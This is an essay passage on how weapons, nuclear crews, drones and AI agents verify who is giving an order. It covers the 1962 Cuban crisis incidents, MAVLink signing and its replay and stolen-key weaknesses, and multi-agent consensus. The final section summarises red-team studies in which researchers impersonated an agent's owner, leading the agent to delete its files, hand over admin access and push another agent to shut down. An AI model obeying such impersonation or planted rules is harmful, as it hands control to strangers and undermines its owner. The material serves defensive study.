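The protection can also require little jamming. Under the thirty-second rule, a one-second burst every thirty seconds leaves only 29 clean seconds in between, so permission never returns even though the jammer is silent 97% of the time. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. He uses this as an argument against rules that restore permission too quickly, but it also applies to slow ones. Operator input can still restore permission, because 29 seconds is ample time for a renewal message. The weapon then has to verify that the message is genuine, and a forged renewal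 would be among the most harmful orders it could obey.

Whether a weapon should hold fire when that could leave an enemy safe depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. In the earlier example of a friendly platoon in the search area, a drone needed to be 95% sure that a vehicle was hostile. If jamming lowers its confidence to 80%, the drone should hold fire, even though the vehicle is probably an enemy's. But if a ship is under missile attack, and failing to shoot does five times the harm of shooting down the wrong object, the ship should fire at anything with more than a one-in-six chance of being a missile. Waiting thirty seconds could lose the ship. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defensive weapon needs a different recovery rule from a munition circling near civilians.

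### The robot with a wounded soldier

Withdrawing permission works less well when doing nothing can also kill someone. *Meaningful Human Command*, the April 2026 paper, describes a ground vehicle carrying a wounded soldier. While out of contact, the vehicle leaves its approved route for a detour that exceeds its risk limit, and its commander approves the detour only afterwards. If the vehicle were unarmed, Directive 3000.09 would not apply, so the commander and the designers would set its limits.

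Software built on Oktenli's principle would have refused the detour, because the principle doesn't let a vehicle gain permissions by losing contact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit on risk is 10%, the detour carries a 15% chance of losing the vehicle and everyone in it, and the soldier has an 80% chance of surviving if he reaches a surgeon promptly. The detour then gives him a 68% chance of surviving. If waiting an hour for contact would cut his chance to 50%, refusing the detour would leave him worse off.

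However, the commander may have had reasons for the limit that the vehicle could not take into account. Perhaps it was the only vehicle, and four more casualties were waiting for it. A commander who foresaw the problem could have allowed in advance a risk of up to 20% if the casualty would probably die otherwise. The vehicle could then have taken the same detour without exceeding its authority, and the commander would have made the difficult choice before losing contact.

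The vehicle's journey and the commander's approval are both part of a scenario, so the approval is not evidence that the vehicle's decision was good. A real test would have to include detours that ended badly, and commanders would have to judge each decision by the information the vehicle had when it left the route, without being told whether the soldier lived.

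## Nuclear crews and doubtful orders in October 1962

Nuclear crews have had to choose between a rule and their own judgement. On 27 October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine that could not reach Moscow may have ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. At about the same time, according to one airman, a US missile crew on Okinawa received a launch order whose codes all matched.

Both cases occurred during the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of the island on 22 October, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would withdraw the missiles.

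### A signal that sounded like an attack

Four Soviet diesel submarines had left for Cuba on 1 October. The Americans did not know that each carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy wanted the submarines to surface and identify themselves, and in *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24*, Secretary of State Rusk (1962) had the procedure sent to the Soviet government. Ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges, perhaps with a sonar call meaning "rise to surface". A submarine that heard them was to surface heading east.

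A crew that had not seen this notice would not have known that the explosions were signals. The National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that the submarine commanders said in interviews that they never received it. According to a chronology by the archive, headquarters passed the procedure to them on 25 October, but this claim comes from a book by Peter Huchthausen, who served on one of the American destroyers. Drent (2003), in a review of the evidence titled *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, warns that Huchthausen imagines much of his dialogue and includes some far-fetched material. The submarine B-59 headed east when it surfaced, as the notice specified, but east was also the way out of the area, so its course does not show whether the crew had received the notice.

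Washington had told Moscow what the signal meant, but had no confirmation that Moscow had told the submarines. The destroyers were therefore using the signal without knowing whether the submarine crews could understand it.

### What the witnesses say about B-59

According to American deck logs summarised in the National Security Archive's chronology, the destroyer *Beale* dropped practice charges near B-59 at 16:59 on 27 October and got no answer. The *Cony* dropped five hand grenades at 17:29. B-59 surfaced at about 20:50 with its batteries running low.

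In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team, describes temperatures of 45–50°C, foul air and men fainting at their posts while charges exploded beside the hull. A stronger explosion came after about four hours. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted and had failed to reach the General Staff. He sent for the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to make it ready, shouting, "Maybe the war has already started up there". Savitsky then decided to surface after consulting the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was also aboard.

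Other accounts place the danger after the submarine came up. Arkhipov spoke about that night at a Moscow conference 35 years later, after Savitsky had died. Arkhipov (1997), in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, says that aircraft flew 20–30 metres above the conning tower, dazzled the men on it with searchlights and fired cannon. The captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once below, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at the submarine or past it. But the captain was too dazzled to give any order, and when he could see again, it was clear that the shots were going past. Arkhipov does not mention the nuclear torpedo or any part he played himself.

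Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a more alarming version in an interview described by the National Security Archive (2022). In his account, Savitsky orders a dive and calls for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment are blocking the narrow stairway. According to Peace News, Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59, also remembered a signals officer stuck in the tower, but said Savitsky had already got past him.

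| Witness | Where he was | What Savitsky did | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On B-59, below | Ordered the torpedo readied while submerged | He mastered his anger and consulted two officers |
| Arkhipov | On B-59's conning tower | Gave no order, because the lights had blinded him | He saw that the plane was firing past |
| Ketov | On another submarine | Ordered a dive and the torpedo while on the surface | Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back before he could pass on the order |
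| Leonenko | On B-59, not on the tower | Reached the control room and ordered the torpedo readied | Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw an American light signal |

The witnesses also disagree with the Americans about the shooting. An ensign on the *Cony* remembered that a patrol plane dropped incendiary devices to light its photographs, and that his captain told him to signal an apology for it. Arkhipov counted more than 300 cannon shells. The two might look much the same to a man who has just climbed out of a dark submarine.

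Orlov's memory of how long the pursuit lasted agrees with the logs, which record just under four hours between the first charges and the surfacing, but the logs cannot confirm what Savitsky said. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton 2002) reports that the other submarine commanders did not believe he would have given such an order. Ketov, one of those commanders, either never shared that doubt or had changed his mind by his 2012 interview. The commanders' own draft report of December 1962 describes no such incident. The National Security Archive infers that they wanted to keep it secret, but the report would also omit the incident if it had never happened.

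Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo. Men from his own crew say so, and Arkhipov, who disliked the story, came close to conceding that it was possible. There is no good evidence that the torpedo was close to being fired, and Orlov himself thought an accident was the greater danger.

### What Savitsky could have worked out

Contact with Moscow was unreliable throughout the voyage, so Savitsky could infer little from silence. The explosions told him more. Suppose he thought at first that war was as likely as not, and that over a dozen warships trying to sink him for four hours would have had only a one in ten chance of failing. If they were only signalling, he would certainly survive. The chance that he was at war was then

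(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09.

Few people would reason this way at 50°C with officers collapsing around them. After surfacing, Savitsky had new evidence, some of it reassuring. According to Huchthausen, he realised there was no war when he found a jazz band playing on one of the destroyers.

### Who had to agree

In Orlov's account, there was no vote. Savitsky consulted two officers and then decided himself whether to fire the torpedo. In the popular version, firing it required the consent of the captain and the political officer, and Arkhipov's presence added a third vote. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) gives this version, with Maslennikov in favour of firing.

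The sources also conflict on the formal rule for firing a nuclear torpedo. Drent cites a Russian book by the journalist Aleksandr Mozgovoi, based on interviews with submariners, for the claim that only the minister of defence could authorise it. Ketov remembered looser instructions, given orally. In his account, which The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis When Soviet Subs Nearly Used Nuclear Arms* draws on, a captain could fire in three cases: if the hull was holed below the waterline, if it was holed above the waterline, or if Moscow ordered it. Arkhipov quoted written instructions that let a captain use conventional weapons if he came under armed attack, but the quoted passage does not mention nuclear weapons.

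Captains may well have understood the rule for using nuclear weapons differently from how it was written. Savitsky apparently had no authority to fire the nuclear torpedo under either version, since no account mentions a hole in B-59's hull or an order from Moscow. But he couldn't be certain that the next explosion would leave the hull intact.

Each nuclear torpedo also had its own officer. On B-130, another of the four submarines, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, to impress his political officer. The weapon's security officer told him that it could not be armed without permission from headquarters. Shumkov later told his subordinates that he had never meant to use it, since the blast would have destroyed his own submarine. The story, which Burr and Blanton take from Huchthausen, does not make clear whether "could not" referred to a regulation,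 which a captain in a rage could ignore, or to a physical lock.

### The launch order on Okinawa

Savitsky had no order, but John Bordne, a US Air Force missile mechanic, says that his crew had one that passed every check. Ota (2015) published Bordne's account in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, an article for the Japanese news agency Kyodo.

Bordne's crew was responsible for four Mace B nuclear-armed cruise missiles, which had a range of about 2,300 kilometres. Before dawn on 28 October, he says, the operations centre at Kadena Air Base radioed a coded order to launch. The crew checked the order's codes against their own in three steps, and all of them matched.

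Two things still looked wrong. DEFCON, the US alert scale, runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 for war. Bordne says it stood at 2, but a launch order should come only at 1. The crew also read out the targets and found that only one of the four missiles was aimed at Russia. The launch officer, a captain, stopped the procedure.

Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch* gives the rest of Bordne's story. In his account, a lieutenant in charge of another crew was going ahead with the launch, so the captain sent two airmen with pistols to shoot anyone who tried to launch. Bordne remarked that the major who had sent the order had not sounded upset and might have made a mistake. The captain asked the major to confirm or rescind the order, and seconds later the major, now very nervous, told them to stand down.

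### The veterans who deny it

Six other airmen from the Okinawa sites told Stars and Stripes they disputed the account. Gene Stirewalt, whose team checked the launch crews' work, remembered three alerts on his shift that day but said a near-launch would have left his team "neck-deep" in the investigation. Air Force historians found no record of a near-launch.

Kyodo had reported that a second crew member confirmed the story. When Stars and Stripes traced him, he said he had been in the power room, had heard none of the discussion, and had not known of any launch order until Bordne told him decades later. With the captain dead, that leaves Bordne as the only witness.

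The most detailed rebuttal comes from George Mindling, who worked on the same type of missile in Germany and had left the story out of a book on the subject. In *Near Nuclear Launch*, a 2016 article since reposted, Mindling (2025) found no evidence that Pacific forces ever went to DEFCON 2. He also quotes Carlo Croce, a launch officer on Okinawa in 1965–66, who says that crews had no launch keys and no way of knowing their targets. Croce's account is strong evidence of how the system worked when he served, but some procedures could have changed in the three years after the crisis.

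Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who has studied nuclear accidents, told Stars and Stripes that a mention in the squadron's history would strongly confirm the account, but that its absence would not refute it, because services sometimes cover up embarrassing events. This is fair, but the account still lacks a second witness. If four sites received the order, as Bordne says, dozens of men should have known about it. Mindling thinks that something unusual may have happened and that memory has since exaggerated it. That explanation would fit if one crew misheard or misread one of the three alerts that Stirewalt remembered.

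### When the codes match and the order looks wrong

The check in Bordne's story is a sound idea even if the order never came. A matching code shows that the sender held the code, but the sender could still have sent the message by mistake.

| What is wrong with the order | Would the codes reveal it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider without the codes sent it | Yes | Nothing else needed |
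| Headquarters sent a real launch message by mistake | No | The alert level, or a question to headquarters |
| An officer at headquarters acted without authority | No | A second headquarters |
| Nothing, because a surprise attack has begun | No fault to reveal | It may look like a mistake |

How much an odd circumstance counts depends on how often it would accompany a genuine order. Suppose that, judging by the codes alone, an order has a 90% chance of being intended. If 95% of mistaken orders but only 5% of intended ones arrive below DEFCON 1, then an order that arrives below DEFCON 1 is intended with probability

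(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

If half of all intended orders arrived that way, the figure would be 83%. Mindling says that Mace missiles stood ready to launch at any time, regardless of the DEFCON level. If so, a low alert level is no evidence of a mistake, and the figure stays at 90%.

The targets were even weaker evidence. A missile with a range of 2,300 kilometres, fired from Okinawa, can reach much of China but little of the Soviet Union beyond the area around Vladivostok. Early American war plans had treated China as part of the same enemy. Aiming three of the four missiles outside the Soviet Union may therefore have been normal, and would have looked strange only to a crew that had never seen the target list.

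Relying on context is dangerous because a genuine order is most likely to look strange when it is most urgent. In a surprise attack, headquarters may have no time to raise the alert level first, and an enemy who knew that crews waited for DEFCON 1 would try to block the announcement.

Asking headquarters avoids much of this while the link works, and in Bordne's account it took seconds. However, the question went to the same major who had sent the order. Asking him could reveal a mistake, but if he had decided to start a war, he would have confirmed the order.

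If one crew refuses a genuine order, little is lost, since many others will have received it, whereas a mistaken launch could start a nuclear war. Each crew should therefore demand near-certainty. But if every crew does so, nobody carries out a genuine order, and a country whose enemies expect this can no longer deter them. Crews that judge separately may also reach different answers, as Bordne's captain and the lieutenant did. Higher command can make such disagreement less likely by deciding beforehand which signs must accompany a launch order and sending one of them by a separate route. Every crew would then treat a missing sign in the same way, but an enemy who cut the separate route could prevent all of them from firing.

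### The British prime minister's letters

Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, telling the commander what to do if no order can ever come. Britain keeps at least one of the submarines at sea. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and that neither the prime minister nor a chosen deputy can give orders. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

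No letter has become public. The historian Peter Hennessy, who interviewed former ministers and officials, has described four options: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or put yourself under the command of an ally, usually given as the United States or Australia. Enemies cannot know which option a prime minister has chosen, so a letter that forbids retaliation may deter them just as well as one that orders it.

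The procedure for concluding that the government no longer exists is secret. According to Hennessy, one test is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. A civilian station is a sensible choice because a fault in the Navy's transmitters would not affect it. A broken antenna on the submarine would block reception of both Radio 4 and the Navy's signals, so the commander has to rule that out first.

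The commander also has time, which Savitsky and the Okinawa crew did not. B-59 was hours from running out of power and breathable air, and a missile site on a known island could be attacked within minutes. A nuclear-powered submarine makes its own air and water and can stay hidden until its food runs low, usually after about three months. Opening the letter too early could lead to an attack on behalf of a government that still exists, while waiting another week does little harm. The commander can therefore require many missed broadcasts from several sources before opening it.

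The letter also spares the commander the doubts that Bordne described, because it was on board before the submarine sailed and an enemy can't jam it or send a false one by radio. But the prime minister wrote it without knowing how a war would start, and nobody can correct it afterwards. The instruction "Use your own judgement" leaves the decision to an officer with very little information. An order to retaliate leaves open whom to retaliate against, and a commander cut off from London may not know who attacked.

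## How drones and AI agents check who is giving an order

In Bordne's account of Okinawa, the crew compared the codes by hand and could then argue about whether the order made sense. A small drone has to check many messages a second in software, with nobody aboard to question an order. An AI agent built on a language model, by contrast, usually receives its orders as ordinary text, often with no code to compare, so it has to use the text and its context to judge who is giving them.

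Many small drones receive orders in a message format called MAVLink, which both ArduPilot and PX4 use. The current version, MAVLink 2, lets the sender sign each message. Dronecode Foundation's *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* (2026) reports that more than a million vehicles have used MAVLink, and describes a draft military version that 14 companies tested in July 2026.

### Three commands and three checks

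The ground station and the drone hold the same 32-byte secret key. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, a signed message carries 13 extra bytes: one for the link, six for the time and six for the signature. The sender makes the signature by joining the key to the message and the timestamp, running the result through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit number, and keeping the first 48 bits. A small change to the input gives a completely different number, and there is no known practical way to work back from the number to the key.

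The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. It discards the message if the signatures differ, if the timestamp is older than that of the last message from the same sender on the same link, or if the timestamp is more than a minute behind the drone's own clock.

Suppose the ground station signs an order at noon for a drone to fly to a bridge, and the order arrives a tenth of a second later. The signatures match and the timestamp is the newest so far, so the drone flies to the bridge.

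If an enemy intercepts the order and changes the coordinates, the old signature no longer matches the order. Without the key, the enemy can only guess a new signature, and each guess has a one in 2⁴⁸ chance of being right, or about one in 281 trillion. At a thousand guesses a second, success would take roughly 9,000 years on average.

The enemy could instead record the noon order and resend it unchanged at 12:20, after the ground station has called the drone home. The signature would still be correct, but the drone would discard the recording because its timestamp is older than that of the order to come home. The enemy can't change the timestamp without invalidating the signature, which covers it.

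An enemy who blocks an order and releases it within a minute can still pass it off as current if no later message has got through on that link. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 1.2 kilometres in a minute.

*When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested command signing on an emulated 5G network in which an attacker controlled a base station. The network's encryption protects only the radio link to the base station, so the attacker could rewrite commands there. Without signing, the simulated drone went where the attacker wanted while the ground station showed a normal session. Encrypting the next stretch of the network did not help, because the attacker changed the commands before they reached it. Signing blocked the altered commands, and delivery took about 19 to 20 milliseconds with or without it. Simple scripts stood in for the autopilot, so the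 test is good evidence about signing but weak evidence about a drone in flight.

### Clocks, restarts and long silences

The same researchers set the ground station's clock back to 1 January 2020, and the drone rejected its commands. Under MAVLink, a system that receives a correctly signed message with a later timestamp should adopt that timestamp, so a ground station with a slow clock should catch up once it receives a message from the drone. In the test this did not prevent the rejections, perhaps because the scripts did less than a full ground station would. This correction also requires a working downlink, so if only the downlink has failed, the drone may reject commands that reach it.

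A slow clock on the drone causes the opposite error. Suppose jamming has blocked every message to a drone for two hours, and its clock is two hours behind. The enemy has recorded an order to withdraw and a later one cancelling it. If the enemy replays only the first, the drone will accept it, because it is newer than anything the drone has received and looks current by the drone's clock. With an accurate clock, the drone would refuse any order more than a minute old. A drone that has heard nothing all day can still accept the next genuine order, because silence alone does not invalidate the key.

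A drone whose clock stops when the power is off relies on a stored timestamp until it gets the time from satellites. MAVLink recommends saving this timestamp at least once a minute. But PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that PX4 saves it when someone installs a key and when the drone shuts down properly, and most crews just pull out the battery. After a restart, the stored time is therefore usually when the key was installed, which may be weeks earlier. Until the drone learns the correct time, it might accept replayed messages that were recorded during those weeks. The *Drone Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security organisation, advises keeping timestamps across restarts for this reason.

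False satellite signals could mislead a drone that gets the time from satellites. Under MAVLink, the drone should use the later of the satellite time and its stored time, so signals that set it a day ahead could make it treat every genuine order as a day old. This would continue until the ground station received a signed message from the drone and adopted the same wrong time.

### What a valid signature does not prove

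A valid signature shows that somebody with the key produced the message and that nobody without the key has changed it since, but an enemy may have the key. PX4 stores it in a file on the drone's memory card, where anyone who picks up a crashed drone can read it. The finder can then pose as the ground station and sign orders to every other drone that shares the key. Lamport and colleagues' proof about signed messages assumes that a traitor cannot forge a loyal general's signature, which is false when they share a key.

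A valid signature does not show that the sender still holds command or is acting freely. An officer relieved at noon can still sign orders that pass the signature check at one o'clock if nobody has changed the key. An order signed at gunpoint looks like any other. A second key that seems to work normally but warns the receiver of coercion could help, if the officer were willing to risk using it.

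Withdrawn orders are probably the most common problem when contact is poor. If the ground station signs an order to attack and cancels it a minute later, but only the first message gets through, the drone has a valid order that the station no longer wants carried out. The timestamp shows when the station signed the order, but nothing in the order can show that a later message exists.

PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* lists heartbeats among the messages that the drone accepts unsigned on every link. Without forging any commands, an enemy who jammed the operator and sent false heartbeats might therefore keep a drone from detecting the lost link and returning home.

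### Remedies and their costs

**Separate keys** limit what the enemy gains from one captured drone. MAVLink allows them, but its standard C and Python libraries support only one key per link. Twenty drones and three ground stations would need 60 keys if each drone had a different key for each station. A crew that had to take over a neighbour's drone would also need that drone's key in advance, because a key sent during the mission might not get through a jammed link and could be intercepted on an insecure one.

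Replacing a stolen key is slow under any arrangement. PX4 does not change keys automatically, and it does not allow a key change while the drone is armed. This prevents anyone from locking out the operator during a flight, but drones in the air keep accepting the stolen key until they land. If every ground station loses the key, someone has to reach the drone and delete the key file or reinstall the software.

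Public-key signatures would prevent someone who captures a drone from using its key to forge orders, because that key could only check signatures, not make them. A common scheme uses 64 bytes per signature, compared with MAVLink's six. The slowest radios that *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) lists for MAVLink run at 19.2 kilobits a second and would take about 27 milliseconds to send 64 bytes. That delay is acceptable for an occasional order but not for a rapid stream of steering commands.

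**Expiry** limits the harm when a cancellation never arrives. An order might lapse after ten minutes unless the ground station renews it, which it tries to do every two minutes. If each message has an independent 30% chance of being lost, all five renewals fail about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Ten minutes of jamming blocks all five, so the order lapses. A time limit on orders to Iran's provincial commands would have the same weakness.

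**Requiring several signatures** means that one stolen key is not enough to forge an order. The chance that a valid order gets through depends on how good contact is and on whether the drone needs signatures from particular people or from any two in a group. The figures below assume that each officer sends a signature over a separate link and that the links fail independently.

| Chance that one officer's signature arrives | One officer required | Both of two | Any two of three |
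|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 97% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 22% |

When contact is fairly good, requiring an order from any two of three officers is safer and more reliable than relying on one. It becomes less reliable when each officer's link has less than a 50% chance of working. A jammer close to the drone blocks all three links together, so in that case the extra officers don't affect whether an order gets through.

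**Named successors** can take over if the first commander dies. The drone needs a rule for when a successor's authority begins, but it cannot tell from silence whether the commander is dead or jammed. If the successor takes over after 30 minutes of silence, the drone has no commander in the meantime, and an enemy who has the successor's key can take command by jamming the real commander for those 30 minutes.

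Two commanders may also be active at once, each followed by the drones within range. It helps to number each commander's orders, with 1 for the first commander and 2 for the successor, so that a drone that has accepted an order numbered 2 rejects any later order numbered 1. Drones that haven't received the successor's orders will still follow the first commander, so the group stays split until those orders reach them.

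### How many drones use signing

No survey seems to have counted the drones that have message signing switched on, so the best evidence is about default settings. According to PX4's documentation, MAVLink messages are unauthenticated by default, which is convenient for development, but anyone able to send messages over an unsecured link can end a flight. In March 2026 the US government's vulnerability database listed this as a weakness with a severity of 9.3 out of 10 (NVD, *CVE-2026-1579 Detail*, 2026). The score measures how much harm an attack could do, not how many drones are exposed.

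*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* states that MAVLink systems typically operate on implicit trust, but gives no count. Sonaglio and colleagues say that some operators leave message signing off to make drones and ground stations easier to connect. Both claims are plausible, because a setting that is off by default and takes effort to turn on usually stays off. However, some operators secure the radio link or network instead, so a count of drones without signing would overstate how many are unprotected.

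### How an AI agent decides whom to obey

A language model is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. An AI agent connects such a model to tools so it can send emails, run programs and change files. Because the agent takes instructions in ordinary language, anything it reads could contain an order.

Developers commonly train models to rank instructions by source. Rules from the company that made the model come first, then rules from whoever set up the agent, then requests from the person using it. Web pages, emails and documents come last, and the model is supposed to treat them as information rather than as orders, even if a sentence in an email claims to come from the owner.

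The model learned the ranking from examples, so following it is a strong habit that can fail in an unfamiliar case, whereas a drone's signature check is a fixed calculation. The ranking also covers only channels, so if an owner and a stranger write in the same chat, the model needs some other way to tell them apart.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let 20 AI researchers try to mislead six agents over two weeks. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual computer, and access to email and the chat service Discord. The researchers were looking for ways the agents could fail and did not measure how often each attempt succeeded.

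In one case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an AI agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent refused the researcher because it noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed. In a new private channel, where it had no record of its earlier suspicion, the agent accepted the impostor as its owner. It then deleted its own memory and instruction files and handed over administrative access. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, which suggests that the agents had some resistance to impersonation.

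Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. This would have stopped the impostor, but not someone who had stolen the owner's account.

Impersonation was often unnecessary because the agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from people who were not their owners. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another researcher persuaded an agent to adopt rules from a document that he could still edit. After he added new rules, the agent removed people from the chat server and tried to persuade another agent to shut down. The agent had checked the document once and kept relying on it without checking again. A signature that covered the text would have exposed the change.

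The agents did better against cruder attempts. One refused more than 14 variations on messages disguised as system commands. When a researcher emailed two agents, claiming that he was their real owner and that a thief had locked him out, both refused to follow him. But they confirmed their decision by asking the owner's Discord account, which the researcher had said was stolen. A thief would also have answered that he was the owner, so the reply didn't show who controlled the account. The agents then took each other's agreement as further confirmation, although both relied on that account. Hentsch and Bülow's staff had similarly reinforced each other's pessimism at Montmort.

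In another case, consultation helped. A different researcher asked both agents, which ran on the same model and had the same owner, to move a file. One refused and the other complied. After they discussed the requests, the agent that had refused warned the other that they followed a pattern, and the other agreed to be stricter. Two drones with the same key, settings and correct time would have responded to the order in the same way from the start.

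### Whether groups of agents can agree

Asking several agents and following the group can protect against one agent being fooled, but only if the honest agents can agree. Small models are bad at reaching agreement.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one within 50 rounds. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and its reasons, then voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if, when the group stopped, the honest agents all held the same number and one of them had started with it.

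Only 41.6% of 600 runs without faulty agents succeeded. A few lines of ordinary code could do the task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number anyone sent. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 succeeded 33.3% of the time.

Even with no malicious agents present, warning the larger model that there might be some lowered its success rate from 75.4% of runs to 59.1%. Success fell further when the researchers added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. The honest agents usually failed by running out of time, and seldom by stopping on a wrong or divided answer. Running out of time would also be a serious failure for units waiting to be told whether to withdraw.

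These malicious agents had to send everyone the same message, so they were weaker than the traitors in the Byzantine generals problem.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, improved agreement in a similar game. They used 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2, an even smaller model, and added malicious agents that tried to pull the numbers apart. Before each honest agent received the others' numbers, ordinary software removed the highest and lowest. For example, if the agents expect at most one malicious agent and the numbers are 3, 20, 21, 22 and 48, the software passes only 20, 21 and 22 to the model.

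With this filter, the honest agents agreed in all ten runs with two malicious agents and in all ten with four. Without it, they agreed in one of ten runs with two malicious agents and three of ten with four. In theory, a suitable method exists for up to seven malicious agents among 15 honest ones, so the failures came from how the models updated their numbers. The filter also worked when the software removed six numbers from each end although at most four agents were malicious, which is useful because a defender rarely knows exactly how many agents are malicious.

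Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 72%. The malicious agents were also easy to filter out because they pushed towards the extremes, and they did not know the filter existed. An attacker who chose plausible numbers could get past it. Orders are harder to filter than numbers because "wait", "withdraw" and "attack" have no obvious highest or lowest. Leading models of 2026 are far more capable than the ones in either experiment and would probably agree more often, but these results do not show how much more often.

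### Using judgement only to refuse

A drone checks an order's signature, so urgent or flattering wording doesn't affect the result, but the drone also accepts an absurd order if the signature is valid. An AI agent can notice that an order makes no sense or that its owner never writes that way, but someone who knows what the agent looks for can supply convincing details.

| Situation | Drone that checks signatures | AI agent that judges from text |
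|---|---|---|
| A stranger claims to be in command | Refuses | May be persuaded |
| An old order arrives again | Refuses if its timestamps are sound | May notice, if it remembers the first one |
| An enemy uses a stolen key or account | Obeys | May notice an odd request |
| The real commander has lost the key or account | Refuses | May refuse, or accept a substitute proof that an impostor could also offer |

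A machine could use both checks. Ordinary software would first verify the signature, and the model could then question or refuse a signed order but never approve an unsigned one. A stranger who persuaded the model could make the machine too cautious but could not take command of it.

A model that flags suspicious orders will also flag some genuine ones. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 correctly signed orders come from someone with a stolen key, and the model flags 60% of those and 2% of the genuine ones. The machine then obeys four false orders instead of ten, but it also holds back about 20 genuine ones. With a working link, it can query the flagged orders on another channel within seconds. Without a link, refusing about 20 genuine orders to stop six false ones makes more sense for orders to fire than for orders to return home.

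The restriction also means that a real commander who has lost the key cannot persuade the machine to obey. The two agents in Shapira's study rejected every alternative proof that the supposed owner offered, because he had chosen the proofs himself. They were right to do so, but they would have rejected a genuine owner too. For a lost key, PX4 requires physical access to the drone, which doesn't help while it is flying. A second officer whose key the drone already accepted could restore control by radio, but an enemy would then have one more key to steal.
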